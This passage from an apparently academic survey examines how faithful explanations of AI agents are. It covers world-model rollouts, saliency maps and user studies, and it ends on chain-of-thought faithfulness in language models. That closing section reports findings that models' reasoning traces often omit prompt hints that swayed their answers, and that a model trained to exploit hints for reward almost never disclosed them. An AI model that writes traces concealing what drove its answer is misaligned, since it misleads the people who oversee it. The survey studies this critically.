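There is about a one in three chance that the ten right turns include at least seven crashes or at most three, so the same road could easily look dangerous or fairly safe. If only one right turn in twenty ends in a crash, ten examples will contain no crashes about 60 percent of the time. The left turn has about 9,990 examples, so the standard error of its estimated crash rate is at most 0.005. A contrastive explanation therefore compares a good estimate with something close to a guess, and readers can't tell from the wording which is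 which.

This problem barely changes the overall loss. If five of the ten right turns ended in a crash and the model predicts a crash with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, its loss on those ten examples rises by about 0.5 each. That raises the average loss over 10,000 visits by about 0.0005. Testing the model on new runs of the same policy won't help much, because right turns are just as rare in those runs.

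Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, describe the same imbalance in data from agents that play Atari games. Trained agents often repeat a few good trajectories and use some actions far more than others. Their method alters a picture of the game to make the agent choose a different action, so it needs many varied states labelled with the agent's choice. To get them, the researchers made the agents act at random 20 percent of the time, removed duplicate states and evened out the actions. Without these steps, the share of altered pictures that changed one agent's action fell from 59 to 45 percent.

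They also discarded the random actions themselves, because they only wanted to learn what the agent would choose. Anyone fitting a world model should keep them. With five actions and 20 percent random play, 10,000 visits to a state would yield about 400 examples of each action the agent otherwise avoids, and the standard error in the junction example would fall to 0.025.

Recordings of an agent can also miss whole regions of the environment. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a small grid world and heads straight for the goal, so no recording of it will include the top-right room. The paper's remedy is to have a second policy walk the agent somewhere unfamiliar and then hand back control. Because the agent walks there instead of being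 placed by hand, the spot is guaranteed to be reachable. The exploring policy could be written by hand for the grid world, but this would be much harder in a complicated environment.

Van der Waa and colleagues use the transition model both to train the foil policy and to roll it out, so the missing data affects their foils twice. If the model wrongly predicts that the road to the right is clear, the foil policy can learn to take that road, and the rollout will then wrongly show that this works.

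One can avoid this by testing the alternative in the environment itself. For failures such as a car crash, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, search for small changes to the last few actions that would have prevented the crash. They replay the episode with each change while the other cars behave exactly as before. This requires a simulator that can repeat everything outside the agent's control. Without one, they suggest approximating the environment with a model, which brings the original problem back.

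### When a model treats an action as evidence

Plentiful data can still mislead if the policy receives information that the fitted model doesn't. Suppose a car's policy receives radar signals, while the model receives only camera images. In fog, there is an obstacle ahead that the camera can't yet detect in 10 percent of cases. The policy always brakes for an obstacle, and also brakes in 5 percent of the cases where the road is clear. Out of 1,000 cases, it brakes 100 times for an obstacle and 45 times on a clear road. So an obstacle comes into view 69 percent of the time after the car brakes, and never when it keeps going.

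A model fitted to these records will predict obstacles when the car brakes. That is accurate as a forecast of this car's journeys. But if a user asks what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, the model will predict a clear road, when in fact the obstacle would still have been there and the car would have hit it.

Let $u$ stand for the hidden information, here the radar reading. The model learns

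$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s, a, u)\, P(u \mid s, a)$$

but a question about a foil needs

$$P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s, a, u)\, P(u \mid s)$$

where $do(a)$ means that someone sets the action to $a$ regardless of what the policy would have chosen. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable, made to see whether another changes with it. When the policy chooses the action, the action carries information about $u$. When someone else sets it, it carries none. Ortega and colleagues wrote about this kind of error in 2021, as "delusions" in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from those before it.

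More recordings of the same policy only make the wrong estimate more precise. Random actions help because they are unrelated to the radar reading, so $P(u \mid s, a)$ equals $P(u \mid s)$. But researchers have to label them and fit the model to them separately, or at least give them extra weight, because a few random stops among thousands of deliberate ones would barely change the average.

A rollout that queries the real policy needs every input the policy takes, so it can't leave out the radar altogether. The risk returns when the explanation uses a simplified description of the state, when a copy replaces the policy, or when the policy stores earlier observations that the model doesn't receive.

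Simplified descriptions are common because people can read them. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses causal graphs to explain already trained model-free agents, mainly in MicroRTS, a small strategy game. The policy sees a 16-by-16 map with 27 features per cell. Experts reduce this to counts, such as the number of enemy barracks. For every ordered pair of counts, the system fits a regression that predicts the change in one from the other, holding the rest fixed. It draws an arrow where the estimated effect is reliably different from zero.

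Reading these arrows as causes requires assuming that no hidden variable influences both ends. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption on the grounds that their variables include everything relevant about the state. This is hard to accept for the unit counts, because the policy also receives each unit's position and health. If an enemy near the base prompts the agent to build fighters and also kills some workers, the graph could wrongly show that building fighters reduces the number of workers. The researchers did guard against one hidden variable, the time elapsed in the game, since events typical of the same stage would otherwise look connected.

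They also write that the graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour and aren't meant to recover its internal reasoning. This is a clearer disclaimer than most papers in the field give. Elsewhere, however, they describe a chain from barracks to ranged units to fewer enemy units as a promising strategy "from the agent's perspective".

### How small errors add up

Even with good data, small errors accumulate over a rollout, and one can calculate how far this might distort the explanation.

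Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the model and the environment in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. Run the same policy in both from the same starting state. While the two runs are in the same state, the policy acts alike in both, and one can pair up their random outcomes so that the next states also match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that the runs separate at some point in $n$ steps is therefore at most

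$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \le n\varepsilon$$

and the probability of any event, such as reaching the goal, can't differ by more than this between the model and the environment. With a one-step error of 0.02 and 15 steps, $n\varepsilon$ is 0.30. (The tighter expression on the left gives 0.26.) If the model predicts a 90 percent chance of reaching the goal, the true chance could be as low as about 60 percent.

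The bound holds only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next, which is not the case in the radar example. The value of $\varepsilon$ must also hold wherever the rollout goes, but researchers usually measure the average error over states the policy often visits. A rollout that drifts away from those states may reach states where nobody has measured the error, as happened in the weakened Sokoban models of Chung and colleagues.

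For many models of physical movement, this bound is useless. Suppose a model predicts a single position and is always a millimetre off. Its prediction never exactly matches the true position, so $\varepsilon$ is 1. It makes more sense to measure distance. Let each prediction be off by at most $\eta$, and let one step of the policy and the environment together multiply an existing gap by at most $K$. The gap after $n$ steps is then at most

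$$e_n \le \eta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

With $\eta = 0.02$ and 15 steps, this gives 0.10 for $K = 0.8$, 0.30 for $K = 1$ and 1.44 for $K = 1.2$. A robot that steers back towards the middle of its lane has a small $K$ because it corrects deviations. But a policy may switch from going left to going right at a boundary between states. Two almost identical states can then lead in opposite directions, and no finite $K$ applies. Users are especially likely to ask for an explanation near such a boundary.

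Both bounds describe worst cases, and actual errors may partly cancel.

### Realistic futures that the actions would not produce

A predicted future can look natural even if the given actions would not produce it. A model can easily learn this error from a deterministic policy. Since such a policy always takes the same action in a given state, the model can ignore the action and predict the next state from the current state alone, without increasing its loss. If a user then enters an alternative action, the model may return the same future as before, and the explanation would wrongly imply that the choice made no difference.

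Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, study this issue in world action models, which are robot policies trained to predict both future observations and actions. These are not fitted models, since they generate the action and the future within one system, but the researchers' test would work for fitted models too. They execute the predicted actions and compare the observation $o$ that results with the predicted observation $\hat o$. The consistency score is

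$$c = \exp(-\alpha\, d(o, \hat o))$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, set to 0.1, and $d$ is the mean squared difference between compressed versions of the two observations. A realistic video gets a low score if the robot's actions lead to a different scene.

The researchers tested two models, Cosmos-Policy, which generates actions and observations together, and LingBot-VA, which first predicts observations and then infers the actions that would lead to them. Successful runs generally had higher scores than failed ones. A simple classifier using only the score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. The AUC is the chance that a random success ranks above a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5. However, the researchers calculated these figures only on tasks where successful runs had the higher average score, so the classifier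 would probably do worse on a new task.

On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs scored higher than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues found that the robot in these failed runs had often stalled. The predicted scene became nearly static, and since the real scene hardly changed either, the prediction was accurate. They call this "background collapse". A fitted model could score well in the same way in any environment where little happens from one step to the next. If it barely beats a forecast that nothing will change, its accuracy is weak evidence that it has learned the effects of actions.

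The test also requires observing the action's actual outcome. Researchers can do this for the action the agent took, but for a foil they can do it only if they can return a simulator to the same starting state and try the other action. The foil half of a contrastive explanation is therefore harder to check, and it also has less data behind it.

### Choosing the horizon, the sample and the words

Someone also has to decide how much time the explanation covers. Gajcin and Dusparic consider the last five steps before a car crash and the last ten before a tomato plant dies, and note that a medical failure may require looking back months or years. In van der Waa and colleagues' method, the designer chooses how long the foil policy should follow the user's suggestion, which determines how long the simulation runs.

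The length of the rollout can change the reason the reader sees. Suppose the delivery robot passes a charging point at step 6 and reaches a customer at step 20. A ten-step rollout suggests that the robot turned left to charge its battery, while a 25-step rollout suggests that it turned left to make the delivery. The discount factor used in training could provide a less arbitrary horizon. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 20 steps away counts for 12 percent of an immediate one. But the discount factor describes what training optimized, and a reactive policy has no horizon when it acts.

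When the environment is random, someone must also choose which futures to show. The stepwise rule of van der Waa and colleagues is meant to find the most probable trajectory but can miss it. Suppose the first step leads to place A with probability 0.6 and to place B with probability 0.4. From A, three continuations are about equally likely, the best having probability 0.34. From B, only one is possible. The stepwise rule goes through A and produces a path with probability 0.20, although the path through B has probability 0.40. Van der Waa and colleagues mention building a Markov chain instead, which would keep the alternatives but be harder to put into a sentence.

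An explainer who draws several random rollouts can choose which one to show. If 30 percent of the model's rollouts contain a crash, a set of ten will include at least one with a crash and at least one without about 97 percent of the time. The explainer can then support either "this route is dangerous" or "this route is safe" with a genuine sample from the same model.

The template's first-person sentence names the most common action along the path, which may not be the one the user asked about. If the agent goes up once and then right nine times, a user who asks about going up is told that the agent mostly goes right. The contrastive version lists what happens under the learned policy but not under the foil, so it omits any advantage that only the foil has. Van der Waa and colleagues also describe a fuller version that lists the differences in both directions. A designer who picks the shorter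 version makes the learned policy look better, probably without intending to.

The numbers in the explanations from *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* need similar care. The system finds a contrast by moving a variable just past a threshold in its decision tree, and in one example it compares the agent's 3 barracks with a counterfactual 1.99, which the game doesn't allow. Another explanation says that the agent has fewer than "the optimal number 18" of allied units. A tree that imitates the policy can show where its predicted action changes, but not that any number of units is optimal, and nothing suggests that the policy computes such a number.

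### What people prefer and what they can predict

Researchers have tested explanations of this general kind on people several times, but measured preference, satisfaction or the ability to predict rather than faithfulness.

In a pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 participants pairs of example explanations for the grid with the monster. Participants chose the one that most helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had influenced their choice. They tended to favour explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers note that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial, since the best move in such a simple grid was usually obvious. The study didn't test whether the explanations improved understanding, and participants could just as easily have preferred a well-written false one.

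In one of the two studies that *Distal Explanations* reports, 30 people each wrote explanations for eight clips of StarCraft II agents. These 240 explanations inspired the paper's use of future actions. But before writing each one, participants had to predict on the same page what the agent would do next, which may be part of the reason so many explanations mentioned future actions.

In the second study, 90 participants each saw three StarCraft II scenarios, one without explanations, one with explanations from the hand-drawn causal graph, and one with the new explanations, which add a later action. After each scenario, they answered four questions about new clips. In the scenario where the agent attacks an enemy base, 60 percent of answers were right with the new explanations, against 38 percent with none. In a rescue scenario, the figures were 80 and 62 percent. Explanations can therefore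 help people predict an agent, which is useful in itself.

The new explanations clearly beat the older causal ones only in the third scenario, where the participant and the agent build something together. Participants there gave the right answer 81 percent of the time with the new explanations and 50 percent with the old ones. But the question in this scenario was what the participant should do next, not what the agent would do. An explanation that mentions the next building in the sequence helps participants answer that, whether or not the agent used the sequence to decide. The new explanations also got top satisfaction ratings from about twice as many people as the old ones in the shared task, but did no better in the rescue scenario.

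The evidence in Zhang and colleagues is much thinner. They asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS. With the causal graph, all eight answers were right, compared with four of eight in the control condition. The control condition replaced the graph with feature-importance scores but also let participants look back at earlier states, so the conditions differed in more than the explanation. The researchers call the study exploratory and not designed for statistical comparison. One expert said the graph's links made them more confident in predicting the agent's moves, and another needed the experimenter's help to understand a loop in the graph.

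A reader can predict an agent's actions correctly and still be wrong about its reasons, and only a test in unfamiliar conditions can expose the mistake.

Frost and colleagues ran such a test in their grid world. Participants watched ten videos of an agent, then saw it start in a different room, where it usually failed, and tried to pick its real behaviour from three videos. Those who had seen the agent in a wide range of places chose correctly 36.38 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. Each condition had only ten participants, who answered ten questions each, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing.

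The other two groups did far worse than chance. People who had seen random videos from the usual starting room were right 4 percent of the time, and those who had seen the moments when the agent was most certain of its action were right 14.58 percent of the time. One of the wrong options showed a policy that always succeeds, and many of them presumably chose it because they had seen the agent do well. Every video was a real recording, so modelling error can't explain the wrong answers. The participants had generalized from true but one-sided evidence. The researchers also noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. In a second task, which only required predicting success or failure, the three groups did about equally well, at 63 to 69 percent.

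### Confidence, trust and the agent's goal

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 participants examples of car crashes caused by a trained driving agent. Two groups learned which earlier actions to change, but only one also learned what the car should have done instead. Both groups then had to diagnose nine new crashes without help. The group with the fuller explanations identified the right action in 42.59 percent of cases and found a working correction in 17.03 percent, compared with 42.22 and 18.5 percent for the other group.

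Yet the first group rated its explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence in its understanding of the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. Every group received explanations, so the study doesn't show whether either kind helped. The alternatives were correct, since the researchers had checked them in the simulator, but a wrong forecast from a fitted model might well produce the same confidence.

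Huber and colleagues tested both understanding and trust. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards, so that one mainly pursued blue ghosts, one power pills, and one survival. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and named the object that mattered most to it. Those without explanations scored 0.8 out of 3 on average, and those shown the altered pictures described above scored 1.65. But when participants chose which agent should play on their behalf, either to win points or to survive, those shown the pictures did no better than those without explanations. The researchers had hoped the pictures would help people match their trust to what each agent is good at. They suggest that people also needed to know more about the game, since many assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most points.

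Participants learned more with the altered pictures than with none, but they weren't more satisfied. Evidently, people can learn more without being more satisfied, as well as feel satisfied without having learned more.

A third group in this study saw pictures from an older method. In separate tests, its pictures changed the Pacman agents' actions as intended in only 20 to 28 percent of cases. The group still averaged 1.18 points, compared with 0.8 without explanations. The researchers had predicted the opposite and didn't test whether the gain was statistically reliable. Still, the result suggests people may learn something about an agent from explanations that are usually wrong about the decision they illustrate. A gain in understanding therefore can't prove the individual explanations were faithful.

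Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of forecasts with other explanations in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pacman agents for four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred participants each tried to identify the agent's goal in 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

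Two of the explanations concerned the future. People identified 53.0 percent of goals from a video of the agent's behaviour after a similar moment in its training, and 34.9 percent from a summary of the rewards the agent expected in each of the next 40 time steps. Much of the 34.9 percent came from the agent that tries to lose a life, which people could recognize by the minus sign because it was the only one with negative rewards. Their answers for the other three goals were close to chance. People identified 28.7 and 22.5 percent of goals from two explanations that covered only the next action.

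People shown the reward forecasts had little sense of when their answers were right. They felt confident or very confident about 180 of their 400 answers, but about 37 percent of those 180 were correct. Ratings of how easy or understandable an explanation was didn't track accuracy either. Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on such ratings to judge whether an explanation works. These findings also weaken the preference results of van der Waa and colleagues as evidence that their explanations inform people.

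Towers and colleagues take the right answer about an agent's goal from the reward function used in training, and Huber and colleagues do the same for the object that matters most. A participant can therefore give the right answer without identifying the agent's decision basis. By this standard, someone who watched the CoinRun agent and answered "it wants the coin" would be marked correct, although that agent generally ran past the coin when it was placed somewhere else. To measure faithfulness, researchers would need agents whose decision basis they had established by other means. They could then give participants a mix of true and false captions and test whether they can tell which are true.

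## Comparison with saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture laid over an agent's input that is brighter where the input has more effect on the agent's output. Researchers often use these maps to explain agents that play from images. Like a rollout from a fitted model, a saliency map is made after training, and people use it to explain an action they have just seen. Researchers have critically tested saliency maps for longer than rollouts, and much of what they found also applies to rollouts.

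### From pixels to a map

The simplest saliency map uses gradients. For an output $f$ and a pixel $x_i$, it shows the size of $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. The derivatives of several outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, so these maps are often called Jacobian maps in reinforcement learning.

A gradient can be small even when the policy depends heavily on a feature. Suppose a ghost in Pacman is so close that the agent turns back with probability 0.999. If a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, produces that probability, its slope there is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 at the midpoint. The ghost would look unimportant, although the agent might keep going straight if the ghost weren't there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, calls this gradient saturation.

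Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead blur part of the picture and measure how the policy's output changes. For the frame $I_t$ and the location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi = M \odot A + (1-M) \odot I_t$$

where $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a mask that is strongest at the chosen location and fades out around it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near $(i,j)$ and sharp elsewhere. In Pong, for example, this smears the ball over nearby pixels and makes its position less certain. The saliency of the location is

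$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame blurred. $\pi_u$ returns the policy's logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into action probabilities. The researchers compute this for every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80-by-80 frame requires 256 blurred copies.

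The formula squares the change in each logit, so the map can't show whether the ball made an action more likely or less. Saliency can also be high when the policy doesn't change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose three actions have logits 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball lowers the first to 1.2, the saliency is $\tfrac12 \times 0.8^2 = 0.32$. If blurring the scoreboard raises all three by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because the maps looked sharper.

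### Agents with a hidden hint

Greydanus and colleagues came close to building agents whose basis for decisions was known in advance. They trained agents to copy an expert agent and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame to encode the expert's most probable move. Control agents got random hint pixels, so they had to rely on the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

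The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with bright spots on the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints but not for the controls. This is strong evidence in favour of saliency. A rollout would fail to distinguish the two kinds of agent here, because an accurate world model would predict the same competent play for both, and a caption about returning the ball would fit either one.

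The researchers' interpretation of their Pong agent is less well supported. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent hardly needs to watch the ball because the game is so predictable, and that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against one opponent. But the agent has a memory, and the saliency method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that tracked the ball through earlier frames could produce the same map. In a preliminary test that shrank the memory's contents by 1 percent, the researchers found that memory matters most just before the ball reaches the paddle.

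### Maps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo et al. (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones in 17 stages, starting from the output. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. A faithful map should change a great deal, because the randomized network no longer computes what the trained one did.

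Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same throughout, as did maps from its combination with GradCAM. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages in maps from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. But the signs of the values became unrelated to the originals almost at once, which someone who only looked at the picture would have missed.

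A second test used smaller networks trained on shuffled labels, which they had to memorize. These networks reached over 95 percent accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the label.

Adebayo and colleagues compare some saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any trained model. Just as an edge detector can correctly find the edges in a frame, a fitted world model can correctly predict the next frame without containing any information about the policy.

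Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and there Guided Backpropagation passed. Researchers still run the check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a pass as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees", which is too generous. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it ranks the inputs correctly. (For rollouts the check is weaker still, since randomizing a policy changes its actions and so changes the rollout anyway.)

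Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the check to game-playing agents. Using 1,000 states from each of four games, they found that most of the five methods they tested depended on the learned weights. The maps from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, however, hardly changed when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer, which most directly influences the action. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Measuring only the chosen action's value, instead of the change across all actions, fixed this fault by making the maps far more sensitive to that layer.

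### Moving the bricks and changing the score

Even a saliency map that depends on the right weights can lead people to a wrong explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some would be difficult to test. For example, one paper concluded that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and another that an agent close to its goal "celebrates in advance".

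Atrey and colleagues turn each explanation into a prediction, then test it by altering the game's state. Unlike blurring, this produces a valid game frame. They tested three explanations, using versions of two Atari games in which they could set every object's position.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, and people infer that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move. The tunnel became less salient when researchers shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The tunnel's saliency therefore depended on its position, not just on its being a tunnel.

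In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original. For one type of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. All but one of these correlations are described as insignificant in the text, but three of the four are listed as significant in the appendix. Even the largest accounts for under 8 percent of the variance. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but it didn't show how the agent used the score or how badly it would play without the usual numbers.

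The last explanation was that the Amidar agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. In saliency maps made by blurring, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient during recorded play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the effect on salience was inconsistent and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Something else that varied with distance probably caused the pattern in the recordings.

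In the Breakout and enemy tests, Atrey and colleagues measured changes in the maps but not in the agent's actions. Their results therefore show that people can't safely infer from the map that the agent aims at tunnels, but don't settle whether it does. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by other means.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Some methods give every input a number, called an attribution, and guarantee that the numbers add up to something meaningful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two such guarantees, among them Integrated Gradients and the widely used SHAP. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

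$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the same attribution as it would if its function were considered alone.

Two models with a single input show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. The first model outputs $f(x) = x$. The second model's output rises linearly from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls linearly to 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness gives the input an attribution of 1 in both models, but a slight increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The plain gradient distinguishes them because it is $+1$ for the first and $-2$ for the second.

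Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for reasonably flexible models, including most neural networks, a user with only such attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at questions like "would increasing this input increase the output?" This is a worst-case result over all models that the network could represent, though they also found failures on eight standard datasets. It doesn't cover plain gradients or the blur method, neither of which is complete in this sense. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times with altered inputs. One can do this with any policy, without a world model.

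### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Measures of how faithful an explanation is often conflict. In the Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues hid the whole frame, revealed it a few pixels at a time, starting with the most salient, and recorded how fast the agent's output recovered. On Frostbite, a method that covers patches with black scored 5.65 on state value when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.51 for random maps. When the hidden pixels were replaced with random noise, the method scored 0.56 and the random maps scored 0.88. No method did well on every version of the test. Some were better at finding what affects the value of the current state, and others at finding what favours the chosen action over the alternatives.

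In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that conflicts among faithfulness criteria are often about what the explanation claims. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its decision and $R$ the set of inputs an explanation names. Sufficiency, $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, measures how much the score falls when only those inputs remain, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness, $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, measures how much the score falls without them, and higher is better.

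Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle, and both do. The explanation "because of the radar" has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible here, since the radar alone would have made the car brake. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst, since the car would have braked without the radar. Both scores are correct, because sufficiency measures whether the radar was enough to make the car brake, and comprehensiveness measures whether it was needed. "Because of the radar" could mean either, and a caption on a rollout is similarly ambiguous, since readers can take it as a forecast, an expectation, an aim or a cause.

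Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures in a common form and conclude that an explanation's purpose has to determine which one to use. They cover only explanations that score or select inputs, so their results don't provide a measure for rollouts.

Other work from 2026 also argues against relying on a single number. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 features by altering each one and observing the effect. With a linear classifier, SHAP's attributions correlated modestly with the size of a feature's effect (0.26) but not with its direction (−0.05). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

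Explanations of two equally good models may also differ because the models themselves work differently. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For these cases, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes checking that each model reacts more strongly than the other to changes in the input that its own explanation ranks highest.

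### Where each is better evidence

A saliency map's one clear advantage over a rollout is that it comes from the policy's own function. Replacing the fitted model can change a rollout completely but doesn't affect the map. In the corridor example, policy B always steps right, so hiding the coin doesn't change its output and its map is blank. The blank map contradicts the caption "I am stepping right because that leads to the coin" without anyone having to move the coin. Policy A, which steps towards the coin, would probably react if the coin disappeared. But a slight blur that left the coin visibly on the right might not affect A at all, so how informative a blank map is depends on the change used to produce it.

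Saliency maps made by altering one input at a time also miss inputs that can replace each other. For the car with two sensors, hiding either one alone doesn't change the policy's action, so the map would be blank for both.

Rollouts are better than saliency maps for questions about the future, and their forecasts are easier to check. A saliency map of the current frame doesn't show whether the agent's route ends in a trap, or what would follow from another action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* makes this criticism of saliency methods and offers chains of predicted consequences instead.

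The same paper cites Atrey and colleagues as evidence that explanations made after training can be unfaithful, and argues that its own explanations are more faithful because the world model also helps to train the agent. That gives the model some influence on what the policy learned. But the trained policy is a separate network that picks actions without using the model, so the consequences the model predicts need not be what led the policy to pick a given action.

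Blurring, like a drifting world model, can give the policy inputs that never occur in the real game, and the policy's response to them may be weak evidence of how it makes ordinary decisions.

Readers can misinterpret saliency maps and world-model rollouts in different ways. A saliency map highlights inputs, and readers must infer why they matter, which is how a bright patch in Breakout became "aiming at tunnels". A rollout shows predicted consequences, and its caption adds the word "because", so readers have less reason to notice that anyone has made an inference. Examining the explanation more closely can't refute either interpretation, because the map would be just as bright if the agent used the tunnel's position for something else, and the predicted path would still reach the coin if the agent ignored the coin.

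A well-tested saliency map is therefore better evidence than a rollout for claims about which inputs matter now. Neither is enough to show that the agent acted because of a future it foresaw. Policy C searches for a route to the coin, while policy A only checks which side the coin is on. Both could have maps that highlight the coin, and their rollouts are identical.

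## Comparison with chain-of-thought in language models

A language model usually does better on hard questions if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long one before they answer. A trace reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, so people also use it as an explanation. Researchers now study the faithfulness of these explanations as a field of its own, and they have run more direct tests on traces than anyone has run on rollouts.

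### From question to trace to answer

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the trace and $y$ the answer. The network $\pi$ first samples the trace and then the answer:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid z, x)$$

The second factor contains both $z$ and $x$, so the model can base its answer on the trace, the question directly, or both. If its answer is in effect fixed by the time it has read the question, the trace may only justify that answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning and distinguishes it from traces whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

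*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for post-hoc reasoning by cutting the trace off after each sentence and asking the model for its answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the later steps probably contributed nothing to it. The paper warns that a trace can come before the answer without causing it, so the order is weak evidence. It also points out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, as when a model chooses an answer because of a clue in the question and then correctly reports the clue.

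### Hints that change the answer

The best-known test, which goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), plants a hint in the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. Their paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* showed that features of the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. But the suggestion may also have changed which arguments the model wrote, and those arguments may then have determined the answer. In that case the trace caused the answer but omitted the suggestion that had influenced its arguments.

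Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in the trace 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often to get its reward, the hints appeared in its traces less than 2 percent of the time.

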